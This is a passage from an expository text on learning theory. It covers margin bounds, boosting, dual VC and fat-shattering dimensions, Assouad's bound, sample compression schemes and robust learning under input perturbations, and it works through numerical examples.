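
| Class | Growth of fat_γ | Error from the best single scale | Error from chaining |
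|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, VC dimension d | constant | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| Monotone | 1/γ | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| Bounded linear | 1/γ² | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| Lipschitz, ten dimensions | 1/γ¹⁰ | n^(−1/12) | n^(−1/10) |

If fat_γ grows more slowly than 1/γ², the coarse scales dominate the chain and the error has the same order as for a binary class. If it grows faster, the fine scales dominate and the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, even with chaining.

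Numerical bounds differ even more than the rates. If we rescale the linear functions to the range from 0 to 1 and want a gap of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence, the explicit constants in Bartlett and Long's proof give a sample size of more than a billion, while the direct Rademacher calculation gives about 140. We can't calculate a sample size from the 2026 theorems because their constants are unspecified. The fat-shattering dimension is good for showing that a class has uniform convergence and for finding the rate, but for a numerical bound it is much better to calculate the Rademacher complexity directly when the class allows it.

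### Margin bounds for classification

Many classifiers compute a real-valued score f(x) and predict the label +1 or −1 from its sign. The margin of an example (x, y) is y f(x), which is positive if the prediction is correct and large if the score is also far from zero. For ρ > 0, let Rₙ^ρ(f) be the fraction of the sample with margin below ρ. This fraction includes all the errors and the correct predictions with |f(x)| < ρ.

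To bound the error rate R(f), use a loss that is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin ρ, and stays there. Its true average is at least R(f), and its sample average is at most Rₙ^ρ(f). The loss changes by at most 1/ρ per unit of score, and by the contraction principle such a loss multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/ρ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

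R(f) ≤ Rₙ^ρ(f) + 2 Rad/ρ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For linear scores, Rad is at most BR/√n, a bound that does not involve the number of features. This is the main theoretical argument for support vector machines, which look for a separating half-space with a large margin. They often use kernels, which compute inner products in a space with very many or even infinitely many features, where the VC dimension gives no useful bound.

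Suppose a document classifier uses a million word features, with inputs and weights scaled to length at most 1. Of its 100,000 training documents, 2% have a margin below 0.1. With 95% confidence, the margin bound then puts the error rate at no more than 0.020 + 0.063 + 0.004 = 0.087, or 8.7%. The VC dimension is about a million, more than the 200,000 points in the VC inequality, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

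Now take ten features, one of them constant to provide the offset, with the same scaling and sample size. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of the sample, 6% of the points have a margin below 0.01, and 30% have a margin below 0.05. The margin bound is 70% for ρ = 0.01 and 43% for ρ = 0.05, and no other ρ could bring it below 19%. The VC inequality gives 14.5%, and Portier's relative version gives 7%. With few features and small margins, the VC bound is better. Both bounds are easy to compute, so it makes sense to split δ between them and use the smaller result.

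These margin calculations assume that we fixed ρ before seeing the data. Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020), in *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, allow any ρ by taking a union bound over the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In their bound, this halves the radius of the cover and adds a term of order log log(1/ρ) to the logarithm.

### Margin bounds with the fat-shattering dimension

In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved a margin bound with fat_{ρ/16} in place of the VC dimension. He also stated a sharper version without proof, for the case where few examples have small margins. Cortes and colleagues proved a bound of this kind using covers. Clip all scores to the range from −ρ to ρ and take a cover at radius ρ/2 in the maximum distance. If f mislabels a point, its representative has a margin of at most ρ/2 there. If the representative's margin is below ρ/2, the margin of f is below ρ. We can therefore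 count errors for finitely many representatives and draw conclusions about every f. Their theorem implies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ^ρ(f) + 2 √(Rₙ^ρ(f) A/n) + 4A/n,

where A is ln(4/δ) plus the logarithm of the covering number. With d = fat_{ρ/16}, that logarithm is at most 0.7 × (1 + d log₂(578n) log₂(34en/d)). (The paper's own corollary for the fat-shattering dimension leaves out both factors of 4.)

If no example has a margin below ρ, this bound is of order 1/(ρ²n) for linear scores, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the Rademacher bound is of order 1/(ρ√n). But the constants are again very large. For ρ = 0.1, the dimension at scale ρ/16 can be 25,600, and the bound is vacuous for 100,000 examples. With 100 million examples and no margins below ρ, it only guarantees an error rate below 47%. The Rademacher bound is 6.7% with 100,000 examples.

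The order 1/(ρ²n) cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. Half-spaces can label 1/ρ² perpendicular unit vectors in every possible way with margin ρ, so the lower bound for the realizable case applies with d = 1/ρ². For ρ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, every learner has an expected error rate of at least about 0.02% under some distribution that allows this margin.

Allan Grønlund, Lior Kamma and Kasper Green Larsen published sharper bounds for linear classifiers in 2020, which Cortes and colleagues' general result matches up to logarithmic factors. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues point out that lower bounds in the 2020 paper make one logarithm unavoidable for random samples. A random sample of order 1/(ερ²) points can miss a half-space of probability ε, even if any point within distance ρ of the half-space counts as hitting it. If we can choose the points ourselves, anywhere in the space,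 a set of that order is enough to hit every such half-space in this sense.

### Boosting

Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost compute a score by taking a weighted average of many simple classifiers with outputs ±1. The VC dimension of the combined classifier grows with the number of simple classifiers, but averaging does not increase the Rademacher complexity, as with monotone functions and thresholds. The margin bound therefore does not depend on the number of classifiers.

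On a sample of 100,000 examples, classifiers that compare one of 20 features with a threshold produce at most 4 million labelings, so by Massart's lemma their Rademacher complexity is at most 0.0174. At ρ = 0.2 and 95% confidence, the error rate of any weighted average of these classifiers is at most 18 percentage points above the fraction of examples with a margin below 0.2. The VC inequality gives no useful bound if the average can include any number of classifiers, because a weighted average of enough thresholds on one feature can produce any labeling of points with distinct values of that feature.

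In 1997 Robert Schapire, Yoav Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee used a margin bound to explain why AdaBoost's error on new examples often keeps falling after the algorithm has classified the whole sample correctly. Further rounds can still raise the smallest margins, which lowers Rₙ^ρ(f) while the complexity term stays the same.

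## Measuring the dual class

A boosted classifier may average thousands of simple classifiers. To shrink it, we could draw a few of the simple classifiers at random and average only those. This works if the two averages are close at every input. How many we have to draw depends on the dimension of the dual class, in which functions and inputs swap roles.

### Exchanging functions and inputs

Kleer and Simon write a class as a matrix with a row for each function f, a column for each input x, and f(x) as the entry in row f and column x. The dual class is the transpose of this matrix. Its members are the inputs, with each input x acting as the map that sends f to f(x). Transposing twice gives back the original class.

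The VC dimension d is the largest number of columns on which the rows show every pattern of 0s and 1s. The dual VC dimension d* is the largest number of rows on which the columns show every pattern. If each row is a rule for predicting whether a mango tastes good and each column is a mango, d is the largest number of mangoes that the rules can label in every possible way, and d* is the largest number of rules for which every combination of answers occurs for some mango.

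For half-planes, d is 3 and d* is 2. Two half-planes whose boundaries cross divide the plane into four regions, one for each way a point can lie inside or outside the two half-planes. Three half-planes would need eight regions, but three lines make at most seven. For half-spaces in k dimensions, counting regions in the same way gives d* = k, while d is k + 1.

For real-valued functions, the dual fat-shattering dimension fat*_γ is the size of the largest set of functions f₁, …, f_m with the following property. There are thresholds r₁, …, r_m such that, for every pattern of high and low, some input x satisfies

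fᵢ(x) ≥ rᵢ + γ for the high functions and fᵢ(x) ≤ rᵢ − γ for the low functions.

Each threshold now belongs to a function, whereas in the original definition it belongs to an input.

### Drawing functions instead of examples

If we draw m functions independently from any probability distribution over the class, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between their average and the average over the whole distribution at one fixed input. If the functions take values in [0, 1], then by the union bound 876 draws are enough for the two averages to be within 0.1 of each other at all of a million fixed inputs, with 95% confidence.

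If there are infinitely many inputs, we need uniform convergence over the dual class, where the drawn functions act as the sample and the inputs act as the functions. Every bound for binary classes from the earlier sections then holds with d* instead of d, so on the order of (d* + log(1/δ))/ε² functions are enough to keep the error at most ε at every input. For real-valued classes, the 2026 theorem of Alon, Hanneke and colleagues gives an error of at most 2γ + ε with on the order of (fat*_γ + log(1/δ))/ε² functions. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026) recount in *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* how constructions for sample compression and robust learning use the dual dimension in this way to reduce the number of predictors in an ensemble.

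Here we draw functions from a known distribution, and the bound has to hold for all inputs. When we bound the class's own estimation error, the examples come from an unknown distribution, and the bound has to hold for all functions in the class. The number of functions needed to approximate an average depends on d*, while the number of examples needed to learn the class depends on d.

*Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant et al., 2026) gives another use for d*. Suppose a phone sends a few bits about its position in the plane to a server, which later has to decide whether the phone was inside some half-plane. The phone does not know the half-plane in advance. Both sides know the distribution of positions, and for every half-plane the server's answer should be wrong with probability at most ε.

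Their method selects half-planes one at a time. It adds any half-plane whose answer cannot yet be predicted with error at most ε from the answers for those already selected. Each addition raises the entropy of the combined answers, which is their average information content, by more than 2ε bits. But t half-planes cut the plane into at most 1 + t + t(t − 1)/2 regions, so

2εt < log₂(1 + t + t(t − 1)/2).

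For ε = 0.01 this fails for every t ≥ 938, so the method stops after at most 937 half-planes, and 19 bits are enough to tell the server which region the phone is in. For other classes, the Sauer–Shelah lemma applied to the dual class bounds the number of regions, and the message length is of order d* log(1/ε).

### Assouad's bound

In 1983 Patrick Assouad proved that d* is less than 2^(d+1). To see why, suppose the dual class shatters 2ᵏ functions, and label each one f_s, where s is a different string of k bits. Every pattern of outputs from these functions occurs at some input, so there is an input x₁ at which each f_s outputs the first bit of s. Likewise, there is an input x₂ at which each f_s outputs the second bit of s, and so on up to x_k.

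The function f_s therefore labels x₁, …, x_k with the string s. Since all 2ᵏ strings occur, the class shatters these k inputs, and d ≥ k. Hence d* < 2^(d+1), since otherwise we could take k = d + 1 and get d ≥ d + 1, which is impossible.

With k = 2, for example, the functions are f₀₀, f₀₁, f₁₀ and f₁₁. Only f₁₀ and f₁₁ output 1 on the input x₁, and only f₀₁ and f₁₁ output 1 on x₂, so the four functions produce all four labelings of these two inputs.

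The argument also works with the roles exchanged, so d is less than 2^(d*+1). One dimension is therefore finite exactly when the other is.

The gap can be exponential. Take k = 2ʳ functions f₁, …, f_k, let the inputs be all subsets of the numbers from 1 to k, and define fᵢ(x) = 1 if i is in x, and 0 otherwise. For any choice of outputs for the k functions, the set of indices i where fᵢ should output 1 is itself an input that produces those outputs, so d* = k. But k functions can shatter at most log₂ k = r inputs, and the bit-string argument gives r inputs that they shatter, so d = r. For r = 10, the VC dimension is 10 and the dual is 1,024. With 2,047 functions, d is still 10 and d* is 2,047, the largest value that Assouad's bound allows.

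The class of 1,024 functions is easy to learn. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound for finite classes limits the gap between risk and empirical risk to 0.023 for all the functions at once. Approximating the average of all 1,024 functions with a subset of them is much harder. Any 512 of the functions all output 1 at the input that consists of exactly their indices. The average over all 1,024 functions is 0.5 there, so the error is 0.5. With any 100 functions, the error at the corresponding input is 0.9.

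Swapping the roles of points and functions in the example gives a class with d = 1,024 and d* = 10. Learning this class takes many examples, but an average of on the order of 10/ε² of its functions can approximate any average over the class to within ε.

### Assouad's bound fails for the pseudo-dimension

Kleer and Simon show that Assouad's bound does not extend to the pseudo-dimension. Some classes of functions with values in [0, 1] have pseudo-dimension 1, but their dual classes have infinite pseudo-dimension. Kleer and Simon report that people sometimes assume the bound for other dimensions too, and cite a 2019 paper on sample compression for real-valued learners as an example.

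Monotone functions are a simple example. Let each input be a non-decreasing curve g from [0, 1] to [0, 1], and let the class contain, for each t in [0, 1], the function that maps g to g(t). Given two curves g and h, each with its own threshold, each curve can rise above its threshold as t increases but can't fall back below it. If g is above its threshold and h below at one value of t, the reverse therefore can't happen at another. So no two curves can be shattered, and the pseudo-dimension is 1. The dual of this class is the class of monotone functions, whose pseudo-dimension is infinite. Even the dual's fat-shattering dimension is 5 at γ = 0.1 and 50 at γ = 0.01, while Assouad's bound, if it applied here, would allow at most 3.

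The bit-string proof fails because the dual class can shatter 2ᵏ functions using a different threshold for each. There is still an input x₁ at which f_s is above its own threshold exactly when the first bit of s is 1, but shattering x₁ in the original class requires one threshold at x₁ that works for all functions. If f₀₀ has threshold 0.9 and f₁₀ has threshold 0.1, f₀₀ may output 0.8 at x₁ and count as low while f₁₀ outputs 0.2 and counts as high. No single threshold can count 0.8 as low and 0.2 as high.

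If all the functions share one threshold, the proof goes through unchanged. This gives an upper bound for functions with values in [0, 1]. If the dual class shatters a set of functions at scale γ, the earlier rounding argument finds a fraction 1/(⌈1/γ⌉ − 1) of them that it shatters with a common threshold at scale γ/2. Applying Assouad's argument to these functions gives

fat*_γ ≤ (⌈1/γ⌉ − 1)(2^(v+1) − 1),

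where v is the common-threshold dimension of the original class at scale γ/2. Since v is at most fat_{γ/2} and at most the pseudo-dimension, either of these can replace it.

The extra factor of order 1/γ is unavoidable. For every d ≥ 2, Kleer and Simon construct a class with pseudo-dimension d whose fat*_γ equals k · 2ᵈ at γ = 1/(2k), for every whole number k. At a given k, the construction uses k groups of 2ᵈ functions each. Functions in the first group output 0 or 1/k, those in the second output 1/k or 2/k, and so on. Every combination of these choices occurs at some input, so the dual class shatters all the functions when each function's threshold is halfway between its two values.

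At any one input, though, the groups are in order, so a threshold can separate functions within at most one group. Every function in a lower group is below the threshold, and every function in a higher group is above it. Kleer and Simon use this ordering to show that the additional groups do not raise the pseudo-dimension. For d = 10 and γ = 0.1, their example has a dual dimension of 5,120, and the upper bound is 9 × 2,047 = 18,423. The upper bound is less than 4 times the example's dual dimension for every d and k.

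### Linear functions are self-dual

Many familiar classes have a small dual dimension. In the product w·x, the weight vector and the input play the same part, so exchanging them turns linear functions into linear functions. The norm bounds B on the weights and R on the inputs also change places, which leaves their product the same. The proof with random signs therefore applies to the dual class as well, and

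fat*_γ ≤ (BR/γ)².

With B = R = 1 and γ = 0.1, both dimensions are at most 100, whereas the general upper bound for the dual contains a factor of about 2⁴⁰⁰. Adding an offset to each function doesn't change the dual dimension, because each function has its own threshold in the dual and we can subtract the offset from it.

We can also calculate how well a few linear functions approximate an average. If we draw m weight vectors independently, the root-mean-square distance of their average from the true mean is at most B/√m, so the expected largest error over all inputs of norm at most R is at most BR/√m. For B = R = 1, drawing 100 functions gives an expected largest error of at most 0.1, whatever the distribution and the number of coordinates. In the tight example with 1,024 functions, using 100 functions still left an error of 0.9.

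### Quantum states and measurements

Linearity alone does not make the two dimensions similar. We can describe the state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, by a matrix ρ with 2ⁿ rows and columns. A yes-or-no measurement corresponds to another matrix E of the same size, and the probability of a yes is the trace of Eρ, which is linear in both the state and the measurement. We can treat the states as functions on measurements, or the measurements as functions on states, and each class is the dual of the other.

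*The Learnability of Quantum States* (Aaronson, 2007) shows that the class of n-qubit states has a fat-shattering dimension of order at most n/γ². If the class shatters k measurements, then for every string of k bits, some state encodes the string so that a measurement can recover any one chosen bit with an advantage of γ over guessing. Earlier results on such encodings, which *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) calls quantum random access codes, limit k to order n/γ². A ten-qubit state has about a million free parameters, but the number of measurements needed to predict most others grows only in proportion to n.

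In *The Learnability of Unknown Quantum Measurements* (2015), Cheng, Hsieh and Yeh studied the dual problem of learning a measurement from its results on known states. The fat-shattering dimension of the class of measurements is of order at most 2ⁿ/γ², and at γ = 1/2 it is at least 2ⁿ. The lower bound comes from a set of 2ⁿ states that a measurement can distinguish perfectly. For every subset of these states, some measurement always gives yes on the subset and no on the rest. The matrix of these states and measurements is the one in the tight example. For ten qubits and γ = 1/2, the class of states has dimension 10 and its dual has dimension 1,024.

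Cheng and colleagues derive both upper bounds with the random-sign argument used for linear functions, but they measure length differently in each. The eigenvalues of a measurement are between 0 and 1, so many of them can be large at once, while the eigenvalues of a state add up to 1. When the inputs are k measurements, the bound depends on the largest absolute eigenvalue of their signed sum, which is typically of order at most √(kn). When the inputs are k states, it depends on the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, which can be of order √(k · 2ⁿ). This asymmetry does not arise for ordinary linear functions, which use the same Euclidean norm on both sides.

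The pseudo-dimension hardly distinguishes the two problems. Its upper bounds are 4ⁿ for measurements and 4ⁿ − 1 for states, in line with the number of parameters. The exponential difference appears only at a fixed scale.

| Class | Dimension | Dual dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces in nine dimensions | 10 | 9 |
| 1,024 functions on all subsets of their indices | 10 | 1,024 |
| Monotone functions, γ = 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
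| Kleer and Simon's example for d = 10, γ = 0.1 | 10 | 5,120 |
| Linear functions, B = R = 1, at least 100 coordinates, γ = 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| States of ten qubits, γ = 1/2 | 10 | 1,024 |

For a familiar class, it is therefore worth calculating the dual dimension directly before resorting to an exponential bound.

### Finiteness passes to the dual

If a bounded class has uniform convergence, its fat_γ is finite at every scale. By the upper bound above, fat*_γ is then also finite at every scale, though it can be far larger. The dual class therefore also has uniform convergence. Anderson and Benedikt (2025) state in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* that a function class is agnostically learnable exactly when its dual is.

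The upper bound compares the dual at scale γ with the original class at scale γ/2. Aiyer and colleagues round to a finer grid to avoid halving the scale. So if the largest gap between a class's sample and true averages eventually falls below 2γ + ε for every ε > 0, the same is true of its dual with the same γ.

The functions have to be bounded. If the curves in the monotone example can take any real value, then at every scale the class of functions that evaluate a curve at a fixed point still has dimension 1, but its dual has infinite dimension.

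Anderson and Benedikt prove that in online learning, where an adversary may choose the examples one at a time, it is also true that if a class is agnostically learnable, so is its dual. The relevant dimension measures the depth of a tree of successive examples instead of the size of a set. *Encoding orders and trees in real-valued functions* (2026) shows that if this dimension is t at some scale, then the dual's dimension at slightly more than twice that scale is at most a constant times 2^(2^(t+2)). This bound is doubly exponential, compared with the single exponential in Assouad's bound.

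In some problems, we want to learn the dual class itself. For example, a database might store the fraction of its records that fall in each of several rectangles, where a rectangle is a range of ages and a range of incomes, and we might use these fractions to estimate the fraction for a new rectangle. Each training example is then a rectangle and its fraction, and the unknown is a distribution over points. If all records were at one point x, the fraction would be 1 for rectangles that contain x and 0 for the rest, so x would act as a member of the dual class. A general distribution gives an average of such members.

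Averaging does not increase the Rademacher complexity, so a bound for the dual class also covers these averages. For a binary class, Anderson and Benedikt show that on the order of (d* log(d*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough. For rectangles, d* is at most 8. The sides of n rectangles lie on 2n vertical and 2n horizontal lines, which cut the plane into at most (2n + 1)² regions. Shattering the n rectangles in the dual class requires 2ⁿ regions, which is more than (2n + 1)² for n ≥ 9. A 2022 bound by Xiao Hu and coauthors grew as 1/ε^(d+1) up to logarithmic factors, which is 1/ε⁵ for rectangles. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, Anderson and Benedikt's bound reduces the requirement from 10¹⁰ examples to 10⁴.

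These results concern agnostic learning. Anderson and Benedikt also found real-valued classes that are learnable from exact labels although their averages are not.

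## Using the dual dimension to shorten votes and compress samples

The dual dimension limits how many functions it takes to approximate the average of a large collection at every input. Its main use in learning theory is in proofs that turn a learner into a sample compression scheme, an idea Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. Such a scheme keeps a few of the n examples, perhaps with some extra bits, and a fixed rule uses them to rebuild a predictor that fits the whole sample.

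### Four mangoes are enough for a rectangle

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces sample compression with the standard example, the class of axis-aligned rectangles. Suppose some rectangle classifies every mango in the sample correctly. We keep at most four good mangoes, those with the lowest and highest color and softness, and rebuild the smallest rectangle that contains them. As in the count of rectangle labelings, this rectangle contains every good mango in the sample and no bad one.

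Littlestone and Warmuth proved that such a scheme guarantees low risk. Suppose it keeps at most k examples and b bits. Before seeing the data, pick up to k positions in the sample and a string of b bits. The rebuilt predictor then depends only on the examples at those positions, so the other examples, at least n − k of them, are fresh test data. As for a finite class in the realizable case, a predictor with risk above ε fits all of them with probability less than exp(−ε(n − k)), and a union bound covers every choice of positions and bits that the scheme might make. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the rebuilt predictor is therefore at most

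(ln(C(n, 0) + … + C(n, k)) + b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

For rectangles, k is 4 and b is 0. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.046%, compared with 0.070% from Portier's realizable bound with d = 4.

If no rectangle fits the sample, we can compress only the examples that the best rectangle classifies correctly. Cai and colleagues credit this idea to Ofir David, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff. The rebuilt rectangle classifies all of those examples correctly, so it makes no more errors on the sample than the best one. Hoeffding's inequality and the same union bound imply that its risk exceeds its error rate on the discarded examples by at most 0.015. The 1971 VC inequality gives a bound of 0.063 on the gap for the same class.

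The compression bound holds even when the VC dimension is infinite. The perceptron algorithm starts with the weight vector w = 0 and adds yx to it whenever it mislabels an example (x, y). If all inputs have length at most 1 and some half-space through the origin separates the sample with margin 0.1, the algorithm makes at most 1/0.1² = 100 corrections before it fits the whole sample, in any number of dimensions. The final w is the sum of these corrections, so it can be rebuilt from the examples that caused them, with repetitions. Counting the possible selections bounds the risk by 0.8% for 100,000 examples, whereas the Rademacher margin bound gave 6.7%.

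### Turning a learner into a compression scheme

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every class with finite VC dimension has a compression scheme whose size doesn't depend on n. Boosting came close, with a majority vote of order log n predictors that each come from order d examples. The question stayed open for about thirty years, until Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, showed that the answer is yes. Their scheme works for any sample that some function in the class fits, and rebuilds a majority vote in three steps:

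1. Find weak predictors. Put any weights on the sample points, adding up to 1. By the realizable bound, some set of order d sample points has the property that ERM on those points alone returns a function that is right on at least two thirds of the total weight.
2. Find a mixture that is right everywhere. Imagine a game in which one player picks a sample point and the other picks a weak predictor, which wins if it labels the point correctly. Against any random choice of points, some predictor wins with probability at least 2/3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a single probability distribution over predictors that wins with probability at least 2/3 at every sample point.
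3. Thin the mixture. By uniform convergence over the dual class, order d* predictors drawn from this distribution are enough for their average to be within 1/8 of the whole mixture at every point. Since 2/3 − 1/8 is more than 1/2, a majority of the drawn predictors is right at every sample point.

The scheme stores the k examples used to build the predictors in the vote, where k is of order d · d*. It also uses about k log k bits to record which examples belong to which predictor. For half-spaces in r dimensions, d* is about r, so the size is of order r² log r. In the worst case, both d* and the size are exponential in d.

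Only the third step uses the dual dimension. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the n sample points would also thin the mixture, to slightly more than 18 ln n predictors, which is 208 for 100,000 points and 498 for a trillion. *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi, 2018) works out a constant for the version with the dual dimension and gets 64(2,309 + 16d*) predictors. For half-spaces in nine dimensions this is about 157,000, which the union bound would require only for samples of about 10³⁷⁸⁸ points. The dual dimension makes the number of predictors independent of n, but the union bound gives a much shorter vote for any real sample.

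The same paper makes the construction faster. The minimax argument involves every weak predictor produced by some set of order d examples, and the number of these predictors grows like n raised to a power proportional to d. Hanneke and colleagues replace this argument with boosting, which finds a suitable mixture in order log n rounds, and then draw from that mixture.

A class with a large dual dimension can still be easy to compress. One such class has 1,024 functions, and its domain is all subsets of their indices. Each function equals 1 on the subsets that contain its index and 0 on the rest. This class has d = 10 and d* = 1,024, so Moran and Yehudayoff's k is of order 10,000. But ten bits are enough to identify a function that fits the sample, without keeping any examples.

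### Boosting the median of real-valued functions

For real-valued functions, Hanneke and colleagues assume that some function in the class gives the correct values, and they require the rebuilt predictor to be within ε of the correct value at every sample point. Boosting for classification raises the weights of misclassified points, so the next predictor has to do better on them. This can fail for real-valued functions because a predictor can be off by the same amount everywhere, and then changing the weights has no effect.

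The paper therefore defines a weak predictor as one that is off by more than ε/2 on less than half of the total weight by a fixed margin, say at most 3/8. It proves that order fat_{cε} ln(1/ε) random examples, where c is a small constant, are enough to find one, because with high probability every function in the class that fits those examples is a weak predictor. The proof uses a ghost sample and the covering number bounds of Mendelson and Vershynin.

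MedBoost, an algorithm that Balázs Kégl published in 2003, combines the weak predictors. In each round it raises the weights of points where the latest predictor is off by more than ε/2, and at the end it takes a weighted median. After on the order of ln n rounds, the median and the quantiles slightly above and below it are all within ε/2 of the correct value at every sample point, which makes it possible to thin the set of predictors.

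To thin the ensemble, they draw functions in proportion to their weights and take the ordinary median of the draw. At a single point, this median can be off by more than ε/2 only if at least half of the drawn functions lie above the band of accurate quantiles or at least half lie below it, which is very unlikely. To bound the error at all sample points at once, they consider the list of values that the drawn functions take at each point. These lists come from the dual class, so fat* bounds the number of representatives needed to cover them. A median never moves by more than the largest change among its inputs, so checking the representatives is enough.

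The thinned ensemble has on the order of fat*_{cε} ln²(fat*_{cε}/ε) functions, and the scheme keeps on the order of fat_{cε} · fat*_{cε} examples, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's summary theorem has only one logarithm in the number of functions, but the proof gives its square. Kleer and Simon point out that the paper misuses Assouad's bound for fat*, but this mistake doesn't affect the compression theorem, because the theorem is stated in terms of fat* itself.

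For some classes the dual factor is small. Functions on [0, 1] whose total variation (the sum of all their rises and falls) is at most 1 have fat-shattering dimension 51 at γ = 0.01. If the dual class shatters m functions at this scale, there are 2ᵐ inputs that produce the different patterns of high and low values. When these inputs are sorted, neighboring patterns differ in at least one function, so some function must switch between high and low at least (2ᵐ − 1)/m times. Each switch adds at least 0.02 to that function's variation, so it can switch at most 50 times, which means m ≤ 8. Eight functions can be shattered by ordering the 256 patterns so that one function switches at a time and all switch about equally often, so fat* is 8. For linear functions with B = R = 1, by contrast, both dimensions are of order 1/ε², and the scheme's size is of order 1/ε⁴.

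### Average loss needs only a short ensemble

Regression labels usually contain noise, so no function in the class fits them exactly. The natural aim is then to match the average loss of the best function in the class. For absolute loss and constant predictors, one example is enough, because the best constant is the median of the labels, and some example has that label. (If n is even, either middle label works.) *Agnostic Sample Compression for Linear Regression* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi, 2018) extends this to linear regression in p dimensions, where p + 1 examples suffice.

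For squared loss, the best constant is the mean. If all labels are 0 or 1, the mean can take n + 1 values, while a scheme of bounded size can rebuild only a bounded number of predictors from such a sample. Exact compression at bounded size is therefore impossible, and we have to allow an average loss of up to α above the best. In 2024 Idan Attias, with Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi, constructed approximate schemes for general classes. The size of these schemes again depended on both fat and fat*, and the four researchers asked whether it could depend on fat alone for squared loss.

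In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues showed that it is, up to logarithms. A few large errors have little effect on the average squared loss. If an ensemble is accurate on all but a fraction α²/64 of the sample, the remaining points add at most α²/64 to that average. In their version of median boosting, each round multiplies the bound on the inaccurate fraction by √15/4, or about 0.968. For α = 0.1, 272 rounds are enough for any sample size n. Being accurate at every point takes more rounds as the sample grows, for example 357 for 100,000 points. Because the number of rounds depends only on α, the scheme can keep the whole ensemble instead of thinning it using the dual class.

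Noisy labels create a second difficulty, because the stored examples don't show which function the ensemble should approximate. The scheme picks a function whose loss on the sample is nearly the lowest in the class, and stores its rounded values at the kept inputs, using a grid for the rounding. To rebuild each member of the ensemble, it takes the first function, in a fixed ordering of the class, that is close to those values. The scheme stores on the order of fat · ln²(2/α) examples and fat · ln³(2/α) bits in total, where fat is the dimension at a scale proportional to α.

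The compression size must depend on α, as the class of all functions from a single point to [0, 1] shows. This class has fat-shattering dimension 1 at every scale up to 1/2. A constant's loss exceeds the best loss by the squared distance between the constant and the mean label, so the reconstructed constant must be within √α of that mean. The scheme therefore needs order 1/√α different outputs, which requires a size of at least order ln(1/α).

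The improvement can be exponential. For n-qubit quantum states, the best upper bounds are of order n/γ² for fat and 2ⁿ/γ² for fat*. The older size bound for average squared loss is therefore exponential in n, while the new one is of order n/α², up to logarithms. The constants are again too large for numerical use. The dimension is evaluated at a scale of at most α/128, so for bounded linear functions with values in [0, 1], it is at least 400,000 when α = 0.1.

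This argument doesn't extend to approximation at every sample point, because that allows no inaccurate points. Zhang and colleagues note that the May 2026 scheme by Aiyer and colleagues for that problem also contains a dual factor.

### Votes that withstand perturbed inputs

The dual dimension is also used in the theory of robust learning, where an adversary may replace each test input x with any member of a set U(x), such as all images that differ from x by a small amount in each pixel. A predictor's robust risk is the probability that it mislabels at least one member of U(x). Robust ERM returns a function that has the lowest robust error on the sample among all functions in the class.

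Robust ERM can fail even if d = 1. Take N equally likely inputs, each with its own large set of perturbations, and let the correct label always be 1. For every set S of inputs, the class contains a function that outputs 0 at one perturbation of each input in S and 1 everywhere else. Let no two functions output 0 at the same point. Then the VC dimension is 1, because at most one function outputs 0 at any given point. But robust ERM may return the function whose S contains exactly the inputs missing from the sample. That function has no robust errors on the sample, and its robust risk is close to 1 if N is much larger than n. A majority vote of any three different functions in this class is right everywhere, since at most one of them is wrong at any point.

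In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that for some classes of VC dimension 1, every learner that outputs a function from the class fails at adversarially robust learning. They also constructed a learner that takes a vote and succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. Its analysis uses a compression scheme whose vote must be correct at every perturbation of every sample input. Because there can be infinitely many perturbations, a union bound doesn't work, so the scheme uses the dual dimension to shorten the vote. This puts a factor of d* in their bound on the number of examples. Attias and Hanneke did the same for real-valued functions in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (2022), with fat* in place of d*.

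Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removes this factor with a learner that uses bagging, a method Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The learner draws random samples with replacement from the original data, runs robust ERM on each, and takes a majority vote. If some function in the class has zero robust risk, the learner's robust risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

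The argument uses a rule φ, fixed in advance, that picks one perturbation φ(x) for each input x. Predicting the label of x from φ(x) is an ordinary learning problem, and the functions f(φ(x)) have VC dimension at most d. Robust ERM makes no errors on the sample for this problem, so its expected error is of order d/n, up to a logarithm. This holds for every fixed φ, including the one that picks, for each x, the perturbation misclassified by the largest share of the predictors that robust ERM returns on different samples, so this share is small for most inputs. The vote can be wrong on a perturbation only if at least half of the predictors misclassify it, which is possible for only a fraction of inputs of order d/n. A sharper bound on the second moment of the error removes the logarithm.

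The vote works because the adversary must choose one perturbation to use against all the predictors, although it can still fool each one separately with a different perturbation.

A learner has only one sample, so Montasser analyzes the effect of leaving out one example. A bootstrap sample of n − 1 draws from n examples misses any given example with probability at least 1/e, and a predictor trained on a sample that misses the example has not seen it. The ideal vote would include the predictors from every possible bootstrap sample. By uniform convergence over the dual class, a vote of predictors from order d* + log(1/δ) random bootstrap samples approximates the ideal vote at every input, including every perturbation.

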